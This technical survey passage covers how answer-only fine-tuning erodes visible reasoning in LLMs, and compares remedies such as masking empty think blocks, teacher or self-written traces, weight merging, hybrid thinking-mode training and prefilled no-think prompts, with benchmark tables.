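Li and Debnath argue that the chat template explains why masking helps some models more than others. That fits their own three models, but it can't account for the differences among the four models that Twist and colleagues studied. The training examples for all four contained an empty think block, so masking always removed it from the loss, but Llama and Olmo still responded differently from Qwen and Nemotron.

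Eight training runs could separate the main explanations. GSM8K includes a worked solution for every problem, so a team could train both Qwen models on the same problems, once with the full solutions and once with only the final numbers, at both learning rates. Every run would mask the empty think block and use the same number of updates. If training on bare answers removes the reasoning traces, both models should lose them when trained on final numbers and keep them when trained on full solutions, at either learning rate. If the learning rate is the cause, whether the models keep their traces should depend on the rate, whatever the answers contain. The team would have to report the echo rate alongside the valid reasoning rate, because otherwise a run full of copied answers would look successful.

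### What training tools do by default

A developer who relies on default settings will often train on the empty block. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the data format determines which tokens the loss covers by default. For a plain list of messages, the loss covers every token except padding. If the data separates prompts from completions, it covers only the completion, which still includes an empty block if the template writes one there.

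TRL also has an optional setting that trains only on the assistant's messages. Hugging Face explains that turning it on for Qwen3 replaces the model's usual template with a modified one. The usual template puts a think block only in the assistant's latest reply. The modified one puts a block in every assistant reply and marks all of it as text to train on. A conversation with five replies and no reasoning would therefore have five empty blocks in the loss instead of one. The setting thus trains the model more to skip reasoning, even though it excludes other text from the loss.

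Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, cautions that training Qwen3 on data without reasoning may affect its ability to reason. *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide for the training toolkit ms-swift, recommends turning on ignore_empty_think, a setting that is off by default and masks the empty think block and the blank line after it. Qwen repeats the advice in its documentation and says that the setting avoids the loss of reasoning ability, but Li and Debnath's maths result shows that masking the block can't guarantee this.

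The ms-swift guide's second option is to add the command /no_think to every question in the training data. The empty block still counts in the loss, but the model can learn to write it only for questions that include the command. The guide gives no test results for either option.

Developers can check a mask before they train. Fireworks AI lets users export formatted examples that show which tokens the model will train on. LASR-Callum describes a simpler check in *The empty-think marker*, using a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B. The training set included 390 examples that each had an empty block of four tokens, counting both blank lines. The loss included 390,921 tokens both with and without the blocks, so the mask had removed all 1,560 extra tokens. LASR-Callum reports no test of whether the model kept its reasoning traces.

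## Putting the missing reasoning back

Masking the empty think block stops training from rewarding it but gives the model no reasoning to learn from. A developer can instead fill the block with reasoning traces from a stronger model or from the model itself. A developer can also train on answers alone and then blend the new weights with the old ones.

### Asking a stronger model for traces

Twist and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each of their 2,674 chemistry questions with its target response and asked for a concise summary of the reasoning steps that lead to the answer, starting with the word "Okay". If the reply had no usable trace, they tried once more. The first attempt produced 1,915 traces and the second another 493, covering 90.1% of the examples. The other 266 stayed in the training set without a trace, in each model's default format, and still trained the model to skip its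 reasoning.

The results depended heavily on the student model. Llama-R1-8B produced valid traces in nearly 100% of its responses on all three test sets, including chemistry, where its rate before training was only 57.4%. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B also kept more of their chemistry traces than with masking. Olmo-3-7B did worse with teacher traces than with any other training method in the study. Its valid reasoning rate fell to 22% on GSM8K and 24% on chemistry, again mostly because traces were unfinished.

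Teacher traces didn't always help with the chemistry itself. With them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at 55%, compared with 44–47% with masking, but Nemotron-7B's peaked at 49%, below the 56% it reached with response-only training. GPT-5-mini could see the explanations already in the target responses when it wrote the traces, so the traces may have added little new chemistry.

Li and Debnath hid the answers from their teachers. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 to solve each problem twice and kept only the traces that reached the correct answer, which left up to six to choose from. After training on these traces, all three of their students wrote valid reasoning in 99–100% of responses to maths problems. Accuracy changed as follows:

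| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Bank messages, same labels | Bank messages, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 96.5 → 94.5 | 78.3 → 73.5 | 69.3 → 83.3 | 72.0 → 74.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.5 → 97.2 | 84.3 → 73.8 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 80.7 → 81.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.5 → 93.5 | 77.7 → 77.2 | 82.7 → 82.0 | 84.7 → 76.7 |

On maths, the teacher traces prevented the collapse that answer-only training caused, with all three chat templates. On the bank messages, Gemma and gpt-oss learned almost nothing about the bank's labels from them, while answer-only training had brought every model above 93%.

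The filter is a likely reason. It removed 1,002 of 7,809 bank messages because no teacher labeled them correctly in six attempts. Li and Debnath found that these were the messages that depend on the bank's own labeling conventions. The messages that remain are those a general-purpose model can already label. Teachers solved 87.2% of messages with 60 labels and 84.6% with all 77, so the filter removed a larger share when there were more labels.

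Li and Debnath recommend keeping traces as a precaution when a company expects to add new labels later. The gpt-oss result counts against using teacher traces this way. The model trained on them scored 76.7% on new labels, below both the untuned model and the model trained on answers alone (83.2%).

### Finding an answer and justifying one

The two teams collected different kinds of text. Li and Debnath's teachers had to find the answer, while GPT-5-mini had to explain an answer it already had. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the correct answer. If a teacher works without seeing $a$, and the developer keeps only the traces that reach it, the surviving traces have the distribution

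$$p(r \mid x, a) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

The usable traces are the teacher's own successful attempts, in the proportions in which it produces them. The probability of each is its original probability divided by the teacher's chance of getting the question right. If that chance is 10%, six independent attempts will produce at least one usable trace only 47% of the time.

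A teacher that sees the answer can write a trace for almost any question, even one that nobody could answer from the question alone. If it is given the label card_payment_fee_charged for a message, it can justify that label, but it could probably justify transaction_fee_charged equally well. A student has to write its trace before it has the answer, so reasoning that fits both labels doesn't help it choose.

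Filtering checks only the final answer, so flawed reasoning can get through. With four news categories, even a random guess passes a quarter of the time.

AWS's *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* compares both kinds of trace on the same data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had Nova 2 Lite write the traces and then fine-tuned Nova 2 Lite on them. One prompt contained only the question, and the other also contained the answer, with an instruction to reason as if it were unknown. The training sets covered medical exam questions, transcripts of congressional hearings and scanned invoices. AWS also tested every model on maths, to measure what it had forgotten. All of these scores are with thinking on:

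| Training data | Medical | Maths | Hearings | Maths | Invoices | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 55.4% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 81.4% | 70.0% |
| Answers alone | 63.8% | 0% | 61.3% | 6.3% | 88.1% | 9.6% |
| Own traces, answer hidden | 66.6% | 67.9% | 55.4% | 73.8% | 86.1% | 67.1% |
| Own traces, answer shown | 65.7% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% | 67.9% |

Training on either kind of trace preserved most of the model's maths ability, which answer-only training had almost eliminated. Neither kind was better on every task. Showing the answer helped most on the hearings, where the model had to extract ten fields from a very long document.

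One possible explanation is that many of the hidden-answer examples argued for one option and then gave another. The untuned model got only about 55% of the medical questions right, and AWS describes no step for discarding traces that went wrong. It put each trace in front of the correct answer whatever the trace had concluded.

Traces that justify an answer can also reveal it. AWS says it removes mentions of the answer from them, but a sample trace it prints for a contract-review task opens with the statement that "the annotation correctly identifies an issue with the clause". The annotation is the answer the model is supposed to write after the trace. A student that learns to reason like this has to choose its answer in the first sentence of the trace, much as it does in an echo trace.

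### Why a model's own style may help

AWS wanted reasoning traces from the model itself because they stay close to how it already reasons. The model assigns high probability to most of the tokens in these traces, so training on them should preserve more of its existing abilities.

Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, tested this with web agents, which are models that read a page and choose the next click or keystroke. Their training data contained expert actions with reasoning from another source. They showed Qwen3-8B the goal, the earlier steps, the page and the expert's action, and asked it to write its own rationale for that action. They then trained the model to produce the rationale followed by the action. The untuned model completed 16.4% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. The trained versions scored as follows:

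| 10,000 training steps chosen | Original traces | Qwen3-8B's own traces |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.5% | 18.2% |
| For relevance and variety | 17.0% | 21.2% |

Training on the original traces barely helped. Training on the model's own traces did better in both rows, but WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks, so even the larger gap amounts to about seven tasks. The model's own traces were also longer on average, which could account for some of the gain.

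AWS found a similar pattern when it mixed traces from two sources. In a dataset of visual reasoning problems, it kept the original traces for half the examples and had Nova 2 Lite write traces for the other half. The resulting model scored 45.2% on its target test, compared with 34.4% when every example had its original trace. Traces from the larger Nova 2 Pro raised accuracy on the target task but lowered general performance, so AWS recommends the smaller model's own traces by default.

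A cheaper way to match the student's style is to choose among traces that already exist. When several teacher traces reached the right answer, Li and Debnath picked the one with the lowest perplexity under the student:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(r) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the trace. Perplexity is low when the student assigns each token a high probability, as it would in its own text. This choice beat ordinary distillation in 16 of 24 comparisons. The average gain was 1.1 points, with results ranging from a 7.0-point gain to a 4.8-point loss. Li and Debnath note that low-perplexity traces also tend to be longer, but did not run a test that held length constant.

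### How another model's text can do harm

Training a language model on another model's text can make it worse at tasks that don't appear in the text. Qwen models trained on another model's replies to everyday chat requests still follow instructions and answer short multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but some get much worse at competition maths, which takes long reasoning.

Replies from stronger models can cause the same damage as replies from weaker ones, so the cause isn't simply that the student is copying a weaker teacher. Lists of numbers from another model have a higher perplexity than its chat replies but do much less harm, so the main problem isn't that the text surprises the student. Random damage to the weights is also an unlikely cause, because if the training data pairs another model's replies with a particular marker in the prompt, the student gets worse only when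 that marker is present.

A better explanation is that the student picks up a way of reasoning that it isn't good at. Reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems with its own habits of setting out and checking steps. A small amount of training on chat replies that the student wrote before the change usually restores most of its maths score, which would be surprising if it had lost the ability itself.

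The harm is far from universal. DeepSeek's students improved greatly when trained on R1's traces, perhaps because they had no established way of reasoning to lose. Gemma's GSM8K score rose by 6.7 points on traces from three unrelated teachers. Olmo-3-7B may have done so badly with GPT-5-mini's short summaries because their style clashed with its own, but nobody has trained Olmo on its own traces to test this.

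### When customers try this with Nova

AWS's *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Nova 2.0 on SageMaker HyperPod* warns that a model may lose its reasoning ability if it is trained with reasoning turned on and the data has no reasoning traces. For such data, it advises turning reasoning off for both training and use. Adding the model's own traces to the data is meant to make turning reasoning off unnecessary.

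However, AWS's *Reasoning capabilities* explains that Nova 2 Lite hides its normal reasoning from the output, so customers can't simply record it. The prompts in the experiments get around this by asking the model to write its reasoning in the visible answer. This text may differ in style from the hidden reasoning, which weakens the case that it matches how the model already thinks. The sample code also calls the first-generation Nova Lite instead of Nova 2 Lite.

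Including reasoning traces for only some of the training examples can leave most of the problem unsolved. In the visual reasoning experiment, AWS removed some of the original traces and left those examples with only answers. The maths score was 66.6% when three quarters of the examples had traces, 21.7% with half and 3.3% with a quarter. When Nova 2 Lite supplied the missing traces, the score stayed between about 64% and 72%. The maths result with half the traces contradicts AWS's advice, given in one place, that traces for half of the data are enough.

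### Hiding part of the trace from the loss

Some researchers use teacher traces to remove visible reasoning. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati ask whether a small student can learn the computation in a trace and then answer directly, which would save time and memory. Their teacher is a thinking version of Qwen3-4B, and the student is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They train on GSM8K and Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments.

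Kalwar and colleagues compare ordinary distillation with a masked version, in which the student sees the question and 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's trace, and learns to predict only the solution. With 1,000 tokens, the student can read much of the teacher's reasoning, but with none it has to get from the question to the solution alone, as in answer-only fine-tuning. This varies how much of the reasoning the student must do without writing it down. They also compare learning from the teacher's responses with learning from responses the student writes itself, and ask how each choice affects performance on unfamiliar problems.

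Masking a real reasoning trace out of the loss is risky for someone who wants to keep visible reasoning, because it teaches the student to use reasoning that is already in its context but not to produce any.

### Blending the old and new weights

Merging needs no traces at all. Feng and colleagues first fine-tune the model on answers with empty think blocks and let it lose its reasoning. They then take a weighted average of the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

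$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The merged model is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned one at $\alpha = 1$. With low-rank adaptation, merging multiplies the trained correction by $\alpha$.

This can work because the choice to skip reasoning behaves like a threshold. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the invented model's probability of closing its think block immediately from 0.1% to 95%. If the gap between the two tokens' scores changes linearly with $\alpha$, that probability falls to 12% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2% at $\alpha = 0.3$. The model then reasons 88% to 98% of the time while keeping 30% to 50% of the correction, including whatever it learned about the task.

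Feng and colleagues choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the reasoning:

$$\alpha^\star = \max\{\alpha \in \{0, \tfrac{1}{K}, \tfrac{2}{K}, \dots, 1\} : \rho(\alpha) \ge \rho_{\min}\}$$

$K$ sets how finely they divide the range. $\rho(\alpha)$ is the reasoning rate on a separate set of prompts from the target task (750 for Rust, 400 for summaries), and they set $\rho_{\min}$ to 1, so every response must contain a reasoning trace. The reasoning rate falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so they can use binary search. They test a value in the middle, move up if every response has a trace and down if not, and stop after at most eight tests. Because each test needs only the start of each response, the whole search adds about five minutes and 25 to 27 cents to training. The search doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

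They compared merging with two other ways of keeping the reasoning. In on-policy distillation, the fine-tuned model writes responses to unrelated prompts, and training pulls its token probabilities back toward the original model's. A KL anchor does something similar, but on the text of the training examples, which contain no reasoning. The other alternative skips answer-only training and uses reinforcement learning on the target task. The table gives averages over the four models. "Other tasks" combines maths, science questions and instruction-following:

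| Method | Rust score | Other tasks | Reasoning rate | Cost | Summary score | Other tasks | Reasoning rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 49.1 | 53.3 | 100% | – | 86.7 | 54.7 | 99.9% | – |
| Answers alone | 55.3 | 49.4 | 49.2% | $4.23 | 89.8 | 42.0 | 34.0% | $1.82 |
| Answers, then merging | 54.7 | 53.9 | 99.7% | $4.50 | 89.2 | 52.8 | 99.7% | $2.07 |
| Answers, then on-policy distillation | 52.2 | 53.1 | 100% | $5.62 | 86.6 | 53.5 | 78.0% | $2.70 |
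| Reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 55.0 | 100% | $26.15 | 60.6 | 55.1 | 100% | $46.62 |

Merging kept nearly all of the average gain on the target tasks and restored almost all of the reasoning. In all eight cases, target scores were higher than the untuned models' scores, by 1.0 to 11.0 points, while the average on other tasks was 0.7 points lower. Adapting each model cost at most $9.17.

A merged model can outperform both of the models it came from. OpenThinker scored 56.9% on Rust before training, 57.3% after training on answers alone and 60.7% after merging, probably because merging combined what it had learned about Rust with its original tendency to reason. Qwen R1-D's score instead fell from 50.1% to 41.6% in the merge. At $\alpha = 0.60$ it would have scored 44.2% and still reasoned in over 99% of responses, so requiring a trace in every response lowered its score by 2.6 percentage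 points.

On-policy distillation worked well on other tasks but sometimes failed on the target task. After distillation, OpenThinker wrote a reasoning trace for only 11.8% of its summaries, although its average on other tasks was back above its starting level. The distillation prompts had nothing to do with summarizing, which may be why reasoning returned on other tasks first.

Reinforcement learning preserved reasoning best but took by far the most compute. On Rust, where a program could test each attempt, it raised scores by only 1.3 points on average. Feng and colleagues used 100 updates, while typical runs use thousands, so longer training might do better. For summaries, each untuned model graded the attempts of its trained copy. OpenThinker and Qwen R1-D often failed to give a readable grade or to prefer a human summary to their own, and their scores fell by 53 and 38 points.

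The search for a merging ratio tests only whether a trace exists, so it can miss other problems. Olmo never stopped reasoning, so the search set $\alpha$ to 1, which left the fine-tuned model unchanged. Merging therefore did not reverse the drop in Olmo's instruction-following score, from 43.3% to 36.5%, after training on summaries. An echo trace would also pass the test. Echoes are unlikely on Rust, where average traces stayed above 1,300 tokens at every merging ratio that kept at least 90% of the reasoning, but the shortest average for summaries was only 276 tokens.

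AWS's results suggest that merging without checking for reasoning can leave a model that still answers without it. AWS also merged its fine-tuned Nova models with the original, using a weight it doesn't report. Maths accuracy recovered to about 70% for the models trained on hearings and invoices, but only to 8.3% for the medical one. That is below the 12.9% that the untuned model scores with thinking off, so the merged medical model had probably not started reasoning again. AWS says self-written traces beat merging by more than 6.5% in target accuracy, but its figures support this only if one picks the better kind of trace for each dataset after seeing the results.

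Merging also can't supply reasoning that the original model never had. In early trials with mathematical proofs, Feng and colleagues saw no significant improvement on the target task. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts that led to it, so a model that needs better ways to search for proofs may have to learn them from reasoning traces.

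## Models trained with a thinking switch

A model fine-tuned only on answers learns to answer without reasoning first, regardless of what the user wants. Developers train a hybrid model both to think and to answer directly, and the prompt selects the mode. The difficulty is mode separation, which means preventing behavior from one mode from appearing in the other.

### How Qwen3 learned two modes

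The Qwen team first taught its largest Qwen3 models to reason, using long traces and then reinforcement learning. It added the no-think mode afterward, in a stage the *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls thinking mode fusion. This stage is supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of two kinds of examples.

The team made the thinking examples by having the reasoning model answer problems from the first stage and filtering its responses. They used the model's own text to try to keep the extra fine-tuning from weakening its reasoning. The no-think examples cover a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play as well as maths and code.

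Thinking examples have either the control word /think in the prompt or no control word, which makes thinking the default. No-think examples have /no_think in the prompt and an empty think block before the answer. In longer conversations, the team inserted both words at random, and each response follows the most recent one. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards the model for obeying the control words.

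The loss shows why the control words matter. Suppose a model can't tell its training prompts apart, and a share $q$ of the examples have an empty block. If $p$ is the probability that the model closes its block immediately, the average loss at that point is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. In answer-only training with empty blocks, $q$ is 1, so the model learns always to skip its trace. An unmarked mixture of equal parts would produce a model that skips it half the time, at random. A control word splits the examples into one group where $q$ is 1 and another where it is 0, so the model can learn a different habit for each. (A real model might also learn to guess the mode from the topic or the difficulty of the question.)

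The smaller Qwen3 models, including the 8B model used in many of the experiments above, learned to switch by distillation instead. They were first trained on a larger model's responses in both modes. They then generated their own responses in either mode, and training moved their token probabilities closer to the larger model's. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full process.

Fusion also let the model answer from unfinished reasoning, which the team hadn't trained it to do. Software can stop a trace at a chosen length, insert a note that time is limited, and close the thinking block. Users can therefore set a thinking budget between no reasoning and a full trace.

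How much thinking helps depends on the task. Turning it on raised the share of AIME'24 problems that Qwen3-32B solved from 31.0% to 81.4%, but raised its score on a test of instruction-following only from 83.2% to 85.0%.

### An empty block in the prompt and one the model writes

An empty thinking block can come before a Qwen3 answer in two ways. If a developer turns thinking off through the template, the template adds the empty block to the prompt, so the model's probability of closing a block early has no effect. If a user only types /no_think, the model has to write the empty block itself, and it can fail to do so.

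Fusion training prepares the model for both cases, because every no-think example has an empty thinking block followed by a direct answer. Answer-only fine-tuning uses the same tokens but usually omits the control word, so the model learns to write an empty block even when the user hasn't asked for one.

After either kind of block, hybrid models often still write out their reasoning in the answer.

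### How cleanly the modes separate

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. They also counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all responses:

| Model | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words | AIME24 accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words |
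|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.9% | 958 | 646 | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote more than the older model and sometimes questioned its own steps. On one competition problem, it left its think block empty but wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in the middle of its solution. Wang and colleagues call this leakage from the thinking mode.

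Leakage seems fairly mild, judging by the reflection words. The decimals in the scores suggest about ten attempts per problem, or 5,000 responses on MATH500. If so, there was one reflection word for every eight responses with thinking off, compared with about 17 per response with it on.

A judge model gave a much stronger result, detecting reasoning outside the think block in 92–100% of no-think responses from three Qwen3 models. But Wang and colleagues' sample prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step", and an ordinary worked solution would count as reasoning under the judge's definition. They don't report the judge's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which would show how much of this reasoning is normal for a model without a thinking mode.

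A fairer test is to train models from the same starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 maths examples, one with only thinking responses, one with only direct responses, and one with a five-to-four mixture of the two. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the thinking responses, and the direct ones came from NuminaMath, a collection of worked solutions.

Training on a mix of thinking and direct-answer examples barely hurt the thinking mode, which scored 86.1% on MATH500, compared with 86.7% for the model trained only to think. The no-think mode changed far more. Its responses averaged 2,971 tokens and contained 64,622 reflection words in total, while those of the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and contained none. The reasoning that leaked into the no-think mode seems to have helped, because the mixed model scored 77.4% with thinking off,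 compared with 53.1% for the direct-answer model. On AIME24 with thinking off, the mixed model used only one reflection word and scored 5%.

### Four ways to reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues then varied the training data and found four changes that made no-think responses shorter:

- **More data.** They trained on 20,000 to 140,000 examples. At the largest size, no-think responses to MATH500 averaged 776 tokens, close to the 609 of the untuned model.
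- **Different questions for each mode.** With 40,000 examples, giving each question either a thinking response or a direct one, but not both, shortened no-think responses to 942 tokens. Accuracy changed by about a point in each mode.
- **A moderately larger share of no-think data.** This shortened no-think responses with little effect on accuracy in either mode.
- **Two phases.** Training first on thinking examples alone, then on the mixture, cut no-think responses from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH500 with 20,000 examples, and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME24.

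The two-phase order matches Qwen3's. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a single mixed run, long reasoning traces dominate training and keep the model from learning when to be brief. If the model can already reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to do so. They haven't tested this explanation.

Their final recipe combines two phases with 140,000 examples. It goes against their second finding by using each question in both modes, because that doubles the number of examples they can make from the same questions. They tested it on MATH500 and on MMLU-STEM, the science and maths part of a large multiple-choice test. These are the no-think results:

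| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words | MMLU-STEM accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 75.4% | 641 | 0 | 66.3% | 427 | 18 |
| 80,000 examples, one mixed phase | 63.2% | 1,086 | 5,917 | 81.0% | 2,014 | 24,653 |
| 140,000 examples, two phases | 63.6% | 586 | 522 | 60.6% | 957 | 4,017 |

The recipe clearly reduced leakage. It maintained accuracy only on MATH500, although Wang and colleagues make the claim more generally. On MMLU-STEM, no-think accuracy fell by 20 points, to below the untuned model's. The model had apparently been using leaked reasoning to answer many of those questions.

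The recipe also reduced leakage in other model families. Llama-3.1-8B used 54 reflection words on MATH500 with thinking off, and Phi-4, a 14B model, used three. But the recipe lowered Phi-4's score, which was 67.8% in no-think mode, compared with 80.0% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Results from different tables in the study are hard to compare. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 59.9% on MATH500 in one table and 75.4% in another. Two hybrids trained on 80,000 examples appear similar, but one's no-think responses are almost three times as long as the other's.

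### Whether one mode costs the other

The finding about the share of no-think data suggests that a developer can add direct answers with little loss of performance. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) found a small loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which already has both modes, on 1,500 hard maths problems with reasoning traces and between 375 and 6,000 grade-school problems with empty thinking blocks. For each of seven ratios, they tried putting the thinking examples first, putting them last and alternating the two kinds.

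When thinking examples outnumbered non-thinking examples four to one, accuracy averaged 22.4% on the hard problems with thinking on and 68.5% on the easy problems with thinking off. When the ratio was reversed, the averages were 19.9% and 70.1%. Across all the runs, the two scores had a correlation of −0.58, so training setups that did better in one mode tended to do worse in the other.

The order of the examples mattered less. Alternating thinking and direct-answer examples gave the best averages, 69.5% on easy problems and 20.8% on hard ones, while putting the thinking examples first gave the worst, 68.7% and 20.2%. This is consistent with the case for two phases, because the second phase in Wang and colleagues' recipe still contains thinking examples. Putting all the thinking examples first means training ends on direct answers alone, which is closer to answer-only fine-tuning.

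These differences are small for test sets of 375 questions, and the setup may have lowered the scores. Responses to the hard problems had to fit in 5,120 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The untuned Qwen3-4B scored only 68.3% on the easy problems, but Lei and colleagues measured 89.9% for the same model on GSM8K with thinking off. Cao and colleagues used hard problems only for the thinking mode and easy ones only for the no-think mode, so their results don't show whether the model was responding to the switch or to the difficulty of the question.

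Another way to start is to merge two models before the mixed training, as the Korean company SK Telecom did for its hybrid model A.X K1.

### Skipping thought without a switch

A user can also try to turn off thinking in a model that never learned a no-think mode. In April 2025, Ma, He and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's response for it. They prefilled the finished think block described earlier, containing one sentence saying that the thinking was over. They named the method NoThinking and tested it mainly on DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student.

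Without thinking, the model wrote a solution and an answer using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than usual. It did as well as with thinking on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems. On maths and programming, it was less accurate on a single attempt but caught up when it had many attempts and only one needed to be right.

NoThinking did best when the token limit was low. At about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on problems from the AMC, a school maths competition, compared with 28.9% for normal thinking. That comparison favors NoThinking, because normal thinking usually takes thousands of tokens, and the software often forced the model to answer before it had finished its trace. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on a single attempt.

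Ma and colleagues concluded that long thinking may often be unnecessary. But their method, NoThinking, removes only the thinking trace, and the solution that follows still contains worked steps. On one set of programming problems, NoThinking barely reduced the number of tokens, and models still did better with thinking, even at low token limits.

Some models start thinking again after the prefilled block. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same prefill on QwQ-32B and added an instruction to give the final answer immediately. They sorted the responses by hand. The model skipped its reasoning on 71.9% of GSM8K questions but on only 23.6% of the harder MATH500 problems. On the rest, it resumed reasoning and usually wrote a second closing tag when it finished.

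| Questions | Share of test | Accuracy with prefill | Accuracy with normal thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning skipped | 71.9% | 37.8% | 94.1% |
| GSM8K, reasoning resumed with a closing tag | 22.4% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| MATH500, reasoning skipped | 23.6% | 52.5% | 99.2% |
| MATH500, reasoning resumed with a closing tag | 75.8% | 97.6% | 95.8% |

The model scored higher overall on MATH500, the harder test, than on GSM8K (87.0% against 53.3%) because ignoring the instruction kept its score up. When it complied, its responses averaged about 30 tokens, too short for the worked solutions that Ma and colleagues' model wrote.

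Zhu and colleagues found that at the end of the prefilled sentence, the model gave the closing tag an average probability of 78% on questions where it then skipped reasoning and about 70% on questions where it resumed. When it skipped reasoning, it also attended more to the prefilled block and less to the user's question. The two groups overlap a lot, so these averages don't explain why the model resumed reasoning on a particular question.

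Many of the wrong direct answers were close to the right ones. For example, the model gave the point (15, −23) instead of (15, −29). Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that it did part of the calculation without writing it down.

They attribute the resumed thinking to reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained only on reasoning traces, follow the prefill more reliably. This remains a guess because only one model was studied closely. QwQ-32B also differs from the distilled models in other ways, and the added instruction means the prompts weren't the same.

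### What remains when thinking is off

A switch, an instruction and a prefill can all fail to stop visible reasoning. Lei and colleagues compared them in six settings:

| Setting | Thinking mode | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | Nothing |
| Thinking off | Off | Nothing |
| Step by step | Off | A request to think step by step |
| Soft | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in but no explanation |
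| Strict | Off | A request for the final answer without any reasoning |
| Prefill | Off | "The answer is" and an open answer box, at the start of the response |

The models tested were Qwen3 with 4B, 32B and 235B parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini's lowest thinking setting is "minimal" rather than off, and only the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models took the prefill. The questions came from two yes-or-no tests, two multiple-choice tests and two sets of maths problems with open answers.

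Besides the empty-thinking and explicit inference rates, they measured how relevant the text before the answer is to the question. An embedding model $\phi$ turns the question $Q$ and the text $T$ into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{relevance}(Q,T)=\frac{\phi(Q)\cdot\phi(T)}{\lVert\phi(Q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(T)\rVert}$$

A response with no such text scores zero. A high relevance score doesn't show that a model reasoned, because a restatement of the question would also score highly. Lei and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the other two measures.

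With thinking off, the amount of visible reasoning depended mainly on the kind of answer the question required. These are the explicit inference rates over all responses:

| Setting | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |

A judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, gave nearly the same rates. Lei and colleagues call the persistence of visible reasoning "thinking inertia". DeepSeek-V4-Flash was typical, reasoning visibly in 99.9% of its open answers.

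The experiment doesn't show that the models carry over a habit from the thinking mode, although the name suggests it. All six models have a thinking mode, so the experiment has no model without one for comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, still averaged about 700 tokens on a maths problem. Much of what Lei and colleagues measured may be the worked solution that any chat model writes for a maths question.

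The strict instruction raised the share of answer-only responses to open questions from almost zero to about 40%, on average across the five models with thinking fully off. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 points. These averages combine models that behaved very differently:

| Model, strict instruction | GSM8K: answer only | Change in accuracy | MATH: answer only | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
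| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The smallest and largest Qwen3 models almost always ignored the instruction, and their accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell sharply in the models that followed it. Qwen3-32B dropped from 93.4% to 44.4% on GSM8K, not far above the 34.5% that Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored after Li and Debnath trained it on answers alone. An instruction can therefore reduce accuracy about as much as fine-tuning does, although the user can remove the instruction.

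Extra text in a response doesn't make up for missing reasoning steps. In the soft setting, every Qwen3-32B response to GSM8K contained some text besides the answer, but accuracy was only 51.8%.

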